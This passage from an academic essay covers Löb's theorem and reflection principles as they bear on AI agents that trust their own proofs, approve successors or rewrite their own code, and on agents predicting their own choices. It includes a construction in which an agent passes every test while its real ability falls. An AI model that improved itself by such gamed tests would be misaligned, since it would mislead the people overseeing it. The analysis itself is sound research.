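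Several logicians on the list defended the analysis. Aatu Koskensilta suggested that seeing what the instances have in common requires the general notion of a well-founded tree, which no single instance requires. *Weaver's error?* replied that Γ₀ is simply an interesting place to stop, and that one can't refute a stopping place. In *Feferman-Schutte*, a response to the philosopher William Tait, Weaver granted that someone might accept every deduction in a system without being able to accept that all of them are valid, but pointed out that the analysis starts from a system the predicativist can accept as a whole.

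Weaver's concession matters for agents in general. If an agent can accept each deduction in a theory without accepting that they are all valid, it can do this with PA, so it never has to begin the progression. If it can't, it seems to have no reason to stop at Γ₀ either.

### From each theorem to all of them

The argument for the implicit commitment thesis can be set out like this:

1. The agent accepts every axiom of T and every application of T's rules.
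2. So it is ready to accept each theorem of T when it sees the proof.
3. So it should accept that every theorem of T is true.
4. That implies Con(T) and both kinds of reflection, and T can't prove these if it is consistent.
5. Adding them to T gives a new theory that the agent accepts, so the argument applies again.

An agent that merely uses T could reject the first premise. The equation agent's rule is to enter only what PA proves, and it could follow this rule as a chess player follows the rules of chess, without any opinion about whether PA is true. If the agent does take the axioms to be true, the controversial step is the one from 2 to 3.

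Nicolai and Piazza show that calling the axioms of a theory T true commits an agent to surprisingly little. They add the word "true" to the language of T, along with rules such as "a negation is true exactly when the sentence it negates is not true" and an axiom that all of T's axioms are true. They call these additions the *semantic core* of the commitment. Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that adding the core to PA, or to any theory that contains a certain weak fragment of PA, yields no new theorems in the theory's original language.

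The usual argument for the soundness of Peano arithmetic (PA) is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem is true. This induction is about truth, but PA has induction only for properties expressible in its own language, which has no truth predicate. An agent that extends induction to a truth predicate can carry out the argument and prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. An agent that doesn't can consistently hold that all its axioms are true and still be unable to prove that they are consistent. On Nicolai and Piazza's view, anyone who accepts a theory T is committed to the semantic core, and whether the commitment extends further depends on why they accept T.

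Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, get to uniform reflection without mentioning truth. They assume two principles:

- *Invariance*: if a very weak theory can verify that every proof in U converts efficiently into a proof in T, then accepting T brings all the commitments of accepting U.
- *Reflection*: if a very weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits the agent to "φ(x) for every x".

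The reflection principle and invariance together take an agent beyond what PA proves, though neither does so alone. For any numbers p and n, PA proves the sentence "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in PA, then φ(n)". If p codes such a proof, PA proves φ(n), and if it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't. Let U be PA with all these sentences added as axioms. By the reflection principle, accepting U commits the agent to uniform reflection for φ, the general statement that for all p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n) in PA, then φ(n). Since PA already proves every axiom of U, invariance implies that accepting PA also commits the agent to this statement.

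Invariance doesn't make Turing's trick work again, because a weak theory can't in general verify that a rigged list of axioms like that of PA* is equivalent to PA. Łełyk and Nicolai also repeat the argument to show that accepting a theory commits the agent to uniform reflection iterated to every ordinal below ω². They expect the commitments to go further.

The logician Cezary Cieśliński appeals to *believability* instead. On his account, every theorem of PA is believable, and if the agent can show that all the numerical instances of a statement are believable, so is the general statement. Each sentence "if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" is a theorem, so uniform reflection is believable. This gives the agent a good reason to accept uniform reflection, but doesn't establish that it is true, and other reasons might outweigh it. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) favors this account over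 its rivals.

Both accounts assume that an agent that accepts every instance should also accept the generalisation. This seems reasonable when the agent can see that the instances all hold for the same reason, as they do here. But it is an extra assumption, and Weaver and his critics disagree about a similar one.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) argues that if the axioms of T are *mathematically certain* for someone, so is □φ → φ. A statement is mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose that the axioms are certain but □φ → φ isn't. Then there must be a mathematically plausible scenario in which T proves φ and φ is false. But a false statement can't follow from true axioms, so at least one axiom would be false in that scenario. Since it is certain that none of them is, there is no such scenario.

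PA's axioms allow structures with infinitely long "proofs", in which □φ → φ can fail, and Brauer needs to rule these out as implausible. We can do this because we know that real proofs are finite, but PA's axioms don't fully express this knowledge. So his argument works for an agent that understands what a finite proof is, but not for one that understands the subject only through the axioms.

### Theories that an agent can rest in

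Dean argues that some well-known positions in the philosophy of mathematics are counterexamples to the thesis. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements it can't prove. His first example is Tait's account of *finitism*, the view that secure mathematics concerns only finite objects and never treats the numbers as a completed whole. Tait holds that finitist mathematics is exactly what primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) proves. PRA has a much more limited form of induction than PA, but uniform reflection for even a weak part of PRA implies all the induction in PA. A finitist committed to reflection would therefore be committed to mathematics that finitists reject.

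Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths we can perceive by grasping the structure of the natural numbers. On this view, Goodstein's theorem and Con(PA) are true but depend on hidden infinitary concepts. Someone could accept both on other grounds, but accepting PA doesn't commit them to either.

Nicolai and Piazza also discuss Edward Nelson, who doubted that exponentiation gives a result for every pair of numbers. Someone who holds a theory suited to those doubts can't accept even uniform reflection for pure logic, because adding it to the theory would yield all of PA.

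Brauer replies that his version of the thesis applies only to someone who has a description of the theory and recognises it as describing what they accept. Tait's finitist can accept each primitive recursive function but lacks the general notion of a function, so can't describe the theory as a whole. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the thesis in its most general form, but defends a slightly weaker version that he thinks is enough for reasoners like us.

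An agent that knows its own program can hardly avoid further commitment as the finitist does, by saying that it has no general notion of what its theory proves, because it has a complete description of that theory. But it can still be like Isaacson if its reasons for accepting the axioms support only those axioms. An agent's commitments seem to depend on why it accepts a theory as well as on which theory it accepts.

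### Being entitled, being obliged and wanting to

Even if the thesis is right, "commitment" may mean several things. Brauer claims that someone certain of a theory is *in a position* to believe its reflection principles, because the evidence they already have supports those principles. An agent is then entitled to add the principles to its theory, but this entitlement may be little help to an agent with doubts. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, asks whether arguing from a theory's soundness to its consistency could give anyone better grounds for believing it consistent. An agent that seriously doubts whether PA is consistent should also doubt whether all its theorems are true, so the argument won't reassure it.

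Dean's formulation is stronger and suggests an obligation. It seems irrational to accept all of PA as true while denying that PA is consistent. But an agent can meet that obligation without adding an axiom, either by not denying Con(PA) or by giving up the theory. For example, an agent that accepts PA together with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent ought to drop that axiom. Adding the combined theory's own consistency statement would only produce a contradiction.

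It is hard to believe that an agent must adopt every justified extension of a theory it accepts. Even ordinary logic doesn't oblige anyone to draw every available conclusion. Someone who believes that it is raining needn't also believe every statement of the form "it is raining or X". An agent that tried to adopt every sound extension of PA would also need to know which orders are well-orders, and no program can determine this in general.

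Whether the agent wants to extend its theory still depends on its goal. An equation agent that wants to fill as many lines as possible could adopt a policy of adding the next reflection principle whenever its current theory leaves a line open. An agent whose goal is to enter only what PA proves may be just as entitled to add Con(PA), but doing so wouldn't help it fill any lines.

The policy would never exhaust what the agent is entitled to accept. A program could carry it out, so if the agent accepts the policy as sound, it has grounds for one more reflection principle, for the policy as a whole. But the implicit commitment thesis would turn this entitlement into a residual drive only if a rational agent also wanted to state everything it is entitled to accept, and none of these arguments supports that.

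Adopting reflection for T also lets the agent accept that everything it could previously prove is true. This doesn't lead to Reinhardt's contradiction, because the program that lists those theorems now describes only the agent's earlier self. An agent with no use for the new theorems has reason to make this change only if it needs to rely on its own proofs in a way the old theory doesn't allow.

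## Whether an agent can prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy

An agent that acts on proofs often has to rely on proofs it can't see. It reuses earlier conclusions without deriving them again, it may delegate part of a search to an assistant, and if it rebuilds itself, the new version will act on proofs the old one never saw. In each case it would help to know that whatever T proves is true. But a consistent T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when it already proves φ. Logicians have found several ways to give an agent something close to this assurance, though all have drawbacks. It is also easier for the agent to do without the assurance than it might seem.

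### Where the approval of a successor fails

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a paper on *tiling agents* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent tiles if it approves building a successor that follows the same rules and can then approve another, much as identical tiles cover a floor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the wider aim of making sure that an agent's reasoning about its future versions is reliable before it starts to improve itself.

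Say that an action b *works* if the agent achieves its goal by taking b. The approval rule is to take b only after T proves that b works. Suppose agent 1 can build agent 2, which reasons from T and follows the same rule. Agent 1 would like to argue as follows:

1. If agent 2 takes b, then T proves that b works.
2. If T proves that b works, then b works.
3. So if agent 2 takes b, then b works.

Agent 1 can prove line 1 by reading agent 2's program. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only for actions that T already proves will work. The Löbian obstacle is that agent 1 would have to prove in advance that every action agent 2 might take will work, and then it would hardly need agent 2.

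The argument does work if agent 2 reasons from a weaker theory whose soundness T can prove. In the sequence that starts with PA and adds reflection at each stage, an agent that reasons from T₃ can approve a successor that reasons from T₂. This can continue for only three generations, because the last agent has only PA and can approve no successor. An agent that starts from T_ω can pick a successor at T₁₀₀₀ or at stage one million, but the stage must be finite, and it limits how many generations can follow. Each successor also knows less mathematics than its builder, although the builder presumably wanted a better agent.

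### Four kinds of trust

The difficulty also affects agents that never build a successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, an agent may take some action once it has verified a sentence A.

In *naturalistic trust*, the agent has an assistant that reasons from the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent knows that A is provable but can't infer A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

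The equation agent could avoid this work by adding Con(PA) to its axioms. Suppose an assistant that uses only PA proves that some equation has no solution. If the equation did have a solution, PA could prove that too, by substituting the solution into the equation, and PA would be inconsistent. So an agent that accepts Con(PA) can accept such results from the assistant without checking the proofs. It doesn't have to assume that everything PA proves is true.

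*Reflective trust* concerns the agent's own proofs. An agent may have a short proof that A is provable when the shortest proof of A itself is astronomically long. The agent can't act on A until it writes out a proof of A, even though it already knows that one exists.

The designer can fix both cases with a small change to the rules that lets the agent act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A. Weaver's other two cases show why this isn't enough.

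*Reflectively coherent trust* concerns general statements. Suppose the agent needs "A(n) for every n" and has proved that, for every n, T proves A(n). It still can't conclude that A(n) holds for every n. One might hope to find a theory in which this step is always valid, but no consistent theory that contains PA is like this. Let A(n) be "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that it proves every instance, by considering two possibilities:

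- If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite check shows this, and T can carry out the check.
- If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

If T could now conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency.

In *disjunctive trust*, the agent has proved "A, or A is provable", but can't prove either half. Intuitively, either half would justify the action. The rule that lets the agent act once it has proved "A is provable" doesn't help, because the agent has proved only that at least one of the halves is true.

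Weaver shows that the agent cannot safely delete "is provable" wherever it occurs. PA proves "if Con(PA) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable", a form of the second incompleteness theorem. The deletion turns this into "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which amounts to the claim that PA is inconsistent.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own solution is to give the agent a new word, *assertible*, for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. He lays down axioms for this notion. If A and "if A, then B" are assertible, so is B. A general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are. If A holds, then A is assertible. He leaves out the converse of the last axiom, "if A is assertible, then A", which would lead back to a contradiction.

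Another axiom is that all the main axioms are assertible. The agent can then argue by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem is assertible, just as one would normally argue that every theorem is true. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver adds a *box rule*, which lets the agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. This rule handles all four cases. In disjunctive trust, for example, A is assertible if it either holds or is provable, so the agent can act.

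Weaver proves that if the theory the agent starts from is sound, the agent will never prove that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But the agent can't prove that its theory is sound, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee this result. For example, adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent theory, but an agent that uses it can prove that 0 = 1 is provable, and therefore assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, the box rule would allow this agent to take any action.

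Weaver remarks in the consistency proof that the axioms for assertibility remain consistent even if every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. So an agent that proves all its theorems are assertible seems to have learned little about itself, because those axioms allow every sentence to be assertible. Assertibility works as intended only if the original theory is sound. It lets the agent act on known proofs, but gives it no new grounds for confidence in its reasoning.

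### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

None of this lets an agent approve a successor that acts on its own, because the agent would have to vouch for everything the successor might conclude. Weaver suggests limiting successors to proving theorems and leaving the actions to the original agent. He reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to do more, in which each agent in an infinite series approves the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical ability. He calls both clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

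One idea is an endless descending chain of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. To make the chain consistent, let Tₙ be PA together with reflection for Tₙ₊₁, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, in which case Tₙ is just PA. If ZFC is consistent, PA can check for any particular n that there is no such number, so each theory does prove the next one sound.

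If ZFC is consistent, then so is T₀. Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that T₀ is inconsistent. But ZFC can also prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, the chain stops at some point and every theory in it is sound, by induction back up from PA. ZFC could therefore prove its own consistency, which by the second incompleteness theorem would make it inconsistent. The same argument applies to the rest of the chain.

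Consistency isn't soundness, however, and Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows that the chain isn't sound. Imagine an endless series of agents, one for each day, and a button that one of them has to press at some point. Agent n searches for a proof in Tₙ, up to a generous limit on length, that a later agent will press the button. It presses the button itself only if it finds no such proof. It can reason like this:

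1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. So tomorrow's agent or a later one will press the button.

The agent therefore leaves the button alone. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses it. Every theory in the chain has proved something false, but no agent finds a contradiction, because on any given day someone could still press the button later.

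The paradox arises only if the chain of agents is endless. With a known last day, the last agent can't leave the task to anyone, so it presses the button, and the agents before it were right to wait. A deadline would thus prevent the failure, but the chain was made endless to avoid having a last agent, and the paradox shows that an endless chain can't be trusted with a task of this kind.

*Parametric polymorphism*, the other construction, avoids the false conclusion by using a weaker statement of the theory's own soundness. A simple version adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, with an axiom for each formula φ: if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1). This theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true, and so the theorems are true. If every theorem is true when κ is n, then the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are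 the theorems.

Suppose agents act only after proving that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. Agent 1 can build agent 2 in one step and knows that this step is safe. It also knows that agent 2 will act only with a proof that the following κ steps are safe. Agent 1 can infer from the existence of that proof that κ − 1 of those steps are safe. Adding its own step makes κ safe steps, so agent 1 can approve agent 2. Agent 2 uses the same theory and rule, so it can approve agent 3 in the same way.

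However, no agent can prove that κ is greater than 0, so for all it can prove, the guarantee may cover no time. From outside the system, we can see that the proof works for every value of κ and that the agents are therefore safe for any number of steps, but they can't draw this conclusion themselves. The method also suits goals of avoiding harm better than goals like pressing the button. If an agent tried to prove that someone will press it within κ steps, the argument would fail at κ = 0, and the agent would have to press the button itself.

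Weaver's version of delegation has a similar drawback. He introduces infinitely many symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, which stand for numbers, each 1 greater than the next. Ordinary natural numbers can't descend forever, so the axioms are true only in structures with infinitely large "numbers".

Another approach restricts the agent's environment rather than its logic. According to Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic facts, such as causal graphs with a particular structure. This helps an agent only if it knows it is in such an environment.

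### Giving up introspection

Löb's proof needs the fact that T proves □φ → □□φ. The corresponding principle for beliefs is *positive introspection*: if an agent believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ. Philosophers and game theorists usually use logics of knowledge and belief that include this principle (Ahrenbach 2024, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*). If we add self-referential sentences to the most common logic of belief, Löb's theorem follows. That logic also includes the principle that agents never believe contradictions, so its agents believe that they are consistent. By Löb's theorem, they then believe a contradiction.

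Ahrenbach drops positive introspection. In one of his two replacement logics, an agent believes φ only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows φ. An agent may then believe something without believing that it believes it.

This blocks Löb's theorem, but Ahrenbach's account of knowledge still leads to a contradiction if an agent can form a sentence D equivalent to "I do not know D". His logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and they also have a rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves. Together with D, these produce a contradiction like Reinhardt's, without using positive introspection. Ahrenbach explicitly wants agents that can think about sentences like D, so he would have to weaken one of the other rules for knowledge too.

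This argument doesn't apply to his account of belief, because beliefs can be false. The account may suit people, who often don't know what they believe, but it suits a program less well, since a program can look up what it has proved. For the equation agent, □φ → □□φ follows from how proofs work, and the agent can't give it up without giving up some of its arithmetic.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

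The second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. Since the 1990s the logician Dan Willard has developed weaker theories that prove their own consistency. Instead of addition and multiplication they use subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than the one they start from. Such a theory can still express "x times y is z" as "z divided by y is x", but it can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Gödel's argument involves combining proofs, and the codes of combined proofs are very large numbers. Roughly speaking, Willard's theories avoid the theorem because they can't prove that all the numbers used in this argument exist.

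An agent can add any true universal sentence to such a theory without making it inconsistent. So the equation agent could take as axioms all the "no solution" statements that PA proves, and keep all of those entries. But it would lose a lot of ordinary mathematics. The result also depends on the definition of a proof. If the theory can prove that any two numbers have a sum, it can rule out contradictions only for a restricted kind of proof.

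A more basic problem is that Willard's theories prove their consistency by having it as an axiom. The axiom amounts to "no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one". Adding a similar axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory. To know that the axiom doesn't cause a contradiction in the weak theory, the agent needs Willard's argument, which uses a stronger theory. So the agent still has to trust something beyond its own theory.

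The logician Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that even PA can prove its own consistency, if we understand consistency as a series of claims instead of a single sentence. Each claim is that a particular derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. To prove the series, he requires a program that turns any derivation into a PA proof of the corresponding claim, and a PA proof that the program always succeeds.

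His program begins by finding the most complex formula in the derivation. Tarski's theorem rules out a truth predicate for all of arithmetic, but PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The program uses the definition for that formula's level to prove that each line of the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, the derivation can't end with it.

Artemov accepts the second incompleteness theorem, which concerns the single sentence Con(PA), so the disagreement is about what counts as proving consistency. His proof doesn't seem to be quite enough for an agent that needs self-trust. The agent learns that, for every derivation, PA proves that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. To conclude that no derivation does, the agent must already trust PA, which is Weaver's case of reflectively coherent trust.

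Artemov's standard is also too easy to meet. A much simpler program checks whether the given derivation ends in 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out that check as a proof. If it does, the program uses the contradiction to prove the required statement. This program works for every theory that contains PA, even an inconsistent one. Artemov could reply that his program gives a better reason, because it shows that each line is true. But it relies on PA's axioms to show this, so it will convince only someone who already accepts them.

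### Whether the obstacle is an artefact

Mathematicians seem to manage without a proof that their own reasoning is trustworthy. They trust Peano arithmetic (PA) because they understand its axioms, because it has produced no contradiction in more than a century of use, and because they check one another's work. An agent could trust PA on similar evidence. Its designer could also program it to rely on its old proofs and those of its successors without requiring it to prove that this is wise. On this view, the Löbian obstacle comes from requiring an agent to justify everything it does inside one formal theory.

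Those who take the obstacle seriously can reply that an agent's good record is weaker evidence about its successor than about the agent itself. The successor may work much faster and on unfamiliar problems, and a single false theorem might do great damage. A built-in rule is no better if the agent can rewrite its own program, because the agent will then need a reason to keep the rule.

They can also say that trust "outside the theory" may not really be outside. If the agent firmly believes that PA is sound and uses this belief as a premise, its real theory is PA plus this belief and everything else it takes for granted. If a program can list everything that follows from these beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to the larger theory, which can't prove its own trustworthiness either.

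This last reply works against an agent that treats its beliefs as certain, but it doesn't show that an agent needs certainty. The agent can think its theory is overwhelmingly likely to be sound without using "my theory is sound" as a premise in proofs, and this is probably how people think of PA in practice. Whether degrees of belief have a Löbian problem of their own is a separate question. The risk from successors is real, but a proof in T that the successor is safe would remove it only if T were sound, which the agent would still have to take on trust. So the critics seem right that the obstacle comes mostly from the approval rule.

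### Changing on proof and changing on tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which follows a version of the approval rule. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how well it would do.

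Such a machine doesn't always run into the Löbian obstacle. For example, it might find a faster way to sort a list and prove that the new code always gives the same output as the old. Both versions would make the same later rewrites, so the machine can compare them without proving that those rewrites are good. The obstacle appears when the new version would make different decisions based on its own proofs, and the machine has to show that those decisions will be better.

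More recent systems rely on tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps a growing archive of agents, modifies them, and scores the new agents on tasks. The system doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But good results on the tested tasks don't guarantee good results on other tasks.

Moser and colleagues ask how far any automatic check on self-improvement could go. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score. A *certifier* is a program that takes p and q as input, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

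No certifier can accept every replacement that improves on a program and reject every replacement that doesn't. Suppose a certifier always accepts or rejects, and that a program is better if it outputs a higher number. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs the certifier on p and q, outputs 0 if the certifier accepts q as a replacement for p, and outputs 1 if it rejects q. So the certifier either accepts a replacement that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is.

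Moser and colleagues also consider a search program that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This search fails in the same way, because the list may contain a program whose output depends on which proposal the search picks. Letting the certifier use randomness doesn't help either, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time, because a deterministic program could calculate how likely the certifier is to accept each replacement and decide on that basis.

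The paper acknowledges that its result about certifiers is close to Rice's theorem. The agent loses only the guarantee of recognising every improvement, no matter how it is written. If the certifier rejects q, then q only outputs 1, and the agent could get the same behaviour from a one-command program that a certifier could easily accept.

Moser and colleagues show that a Gödel machine, or any other system that accepts a change only when it can prove the change is an improvement, will miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the replacements that a given proof system can justify, but no program can list all the real improvements, because confirming one may require showing that the old program never halts.

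Testing works better when programs must succeed within a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed time, and there are finitely many proposals. A tester can then run them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole test inside itself and would exceed the time limit.

However, a series of changes can make the agent worse even though each one passes such a test. In one of the paper's constructions, the original program solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task quickly and fails one more task completely. After ten rounds, the measured score has risen to 10, but the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

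In 2025 Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved a related result about people who rely on a machine. They called a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim and *trusted* if people assume it is safe, and they proved that a system that is both can't match human ability on every task. As in Charlesworth's theorem, the argument uses a program that does the opposite of whatever the system claims about it. A safe system can't answer whether this program halts, but a person who assumes the system is safe can work out that the program runs forever.

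The person has an advantage because they are justified in assuming something about the system that the system can't assume about itself. This advantage doesn't show that people are better at reasoning, since a system that could safely assume a person never errs would have the same advantage over that person.

### Whether the missing certificate is a reason to change

An agent can't get real assurance about the whole of its current theory by changing theories. If it adds reflection for T, it can endorse T but not the new theory it now uses. If it moves to one of Willard's theories, it can prove its own consistency, but the proof gives it no new evidence that it is consistent.

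The agent also has no cause for alarm. No consistent agent with this much arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't judge from the lack of a proof whether its theory is good. If it did find such a proof, it would learn that its theory is inconsistent.

The value of the certificate then depends on whether it would help the agent achieve its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can change both how they act and what they value. They conclude that this ability is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its current goals. Judging this way, the equation agent would see little to gain from the certificate. It can ask its assistants for complete proofs and check them, which takes time, and it loses an entry only when a proof is too long to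 check.

An agent that has to leave important decisions to successors has a reason to look for a better way to delegate, such as parametric polymorphism or a rule that accepts strong evidence in place of proof. But this reason comes from the agent's goals and circumstances, and an agent that could do everything itself wouldn't have it.

The Löbian obstacle makes an agent that strictly follows the approval rule less likely to change itself. The agent can't approve a successor that reasons from the same theory unless it can prove in advance that whatever the successor does will work. It also can't easily approve a more relaxed rule, because it would have to prove that the actions the new rule allows will work. Even when its goals give it a good reason to change, the agent may remain as it is until someone else changes it.

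## What an agent can know about its own choice

An agent that does everything itself can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it still has to choose what to do, and while deciding it may want to know which act it will choose. For some agents no correct answer is possible, and even when one is, a proof of what the agent will do can lead it to do the wrong thing.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and someone first shows it a prediction of its choice. If the agent takes the ten whatever it sees, only "ten" is a correct prediction. If it does whatever the prediction says, either prediction would be correct. If it does the opposite, neither would be. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a predictor facing this last agent must either be wrong or hide its prediction. The agent's behaviour is still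 predictable, because a hidden prediction can be right every time.

The agent can't avoid this limit by making the prediction itself. If it runs a program that predicts its act and then does the opposite of the output, it behaves like Turing's program D, so the program either predicts wrongly or never produces a prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a general version of this limit, that if an agent is free to choose, its choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random.

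Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor can control an agent that does whatever it is predicted to do, by choosing which prediction to show it. But the agent can choose how to respond to predictions. If it always takes the ten, nobody can use predictions to manipulate it, and it is also very easy to predict.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers think that no agent can predict an act while deciding whether to do it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of its options. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, the agent assigns them no probabilities at all.

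Spohn's argument concerns bets. An agent's *betting rate* for an event is the ratio of price to prize at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event. If it would buy or sell for $45 a bet that pays $100, its betting rate is 0.45. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows, for an agent choosing between acts A and B:

1. If the agent has a credence that it will do A, it has a betting rate for A.
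2. The agent is certain that it will do whichever act has the higher expected utility, counting any bet it has made.
3. So it should buy a bet on A if the value of A plus the net gain from winning exceeds the value of B, and refuse if the total is lower.
4. Bets with the same ratio of price to prize can have different net gains.
5. So no single ratio determines whether the agent should bet on A, and it has no betting rate for A.
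6. So it has no credence that it will do A.

For example, suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and someone offers it a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if it takes the $5. It should accept, take the $5 and finish with $15. It should refuse a bet on the same act that costs $1 and pays $5, because accepting would leave it with only $9. So it accepts a bet with a price-to-payout ratio of 0.9 and refuses one with a ratio of 0.2, which would be absurd if the ratios measured its confidence that it will take the $5.

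But a bet on one's own act also gives one an incentive to do it. A tennis player who would lose a match for enough money can still have an opinion, before any offer, about who will win. So the first premise looks wrong, and Rabinowicz grants that one might reject such a strict link between credences and bets. The second premise is also awkward for Spohn, because an agent that knows the ten is worth more, and is certain that it will do what is best, is already certain that it will take the ten.

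In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues that the strong thesis also has implausible consequences. Suppose that in the afternoon you think you are as likely as not to order red wine at dinner. According to the thesis, this credence vanishes when you start deliberating and another appears when you finish, though you may have learned nothing in between. While deliberating, you also couldn't judge that you are more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. The thesis would also rule out some credences about things other than your choice. If you are deciding between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and believe your wife will worry if and only if you choose Iraq, you couldn't have a credence that she will worry.

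These objections seem decisive against the claim that such credences are always irrational. Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek had refuted several bad arguments but hadn't considered the most plausible version of the view. Levi, who answered Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, had also argued that probabilities for one's current options are useless for choosing among them. This claim is more plausible, because an agent comparing two bills needs to know what each is worth, and its chance of taking the ten doesn't affect their worth.

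Predicting an act is different from deciding to do it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts and behaviour, and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely.

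### Epistemic freedom

In 1989 the philosopher David Velleman described a case in which you will order red wine if you believe you will order red, and white if you believe you will order white. Either belief would be true if you held it, so your prior evidence doesn't require you to hold one rather than the other. Velleman called this *epistemic freedom*. He thought people easily mistake it for freedom from causes, although someone whose every thought has a cause could still have it. James Joyce agrees with Rabinowicz and Hájek that agents can have credences about their own acts. Like Velleman, he holds that an agent who regards itself as free needn't base those credences on prior evidence.

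Epistemic freedom doesn't determine which belief an agent should adopt. If either "I will take the five" or "I will take the ten" would come true if the agent adopted it, the agent should adopt the second because ten dollars is more than five. The choice goes wrong if it is based on something other than the value of the acts.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program, the agent, that is offered a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and takes the five. The agent has access to its own source code and that of a second program, the "universe", which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

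The search may succeed, although one would expect it to fail. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. So it takes the five.
4. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
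6. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the texts of the two programs, so PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 2 assumes that the search is long enough to find the proof. The bounded version of Löb's theorem, discussed below, is meant to justify this assumption.

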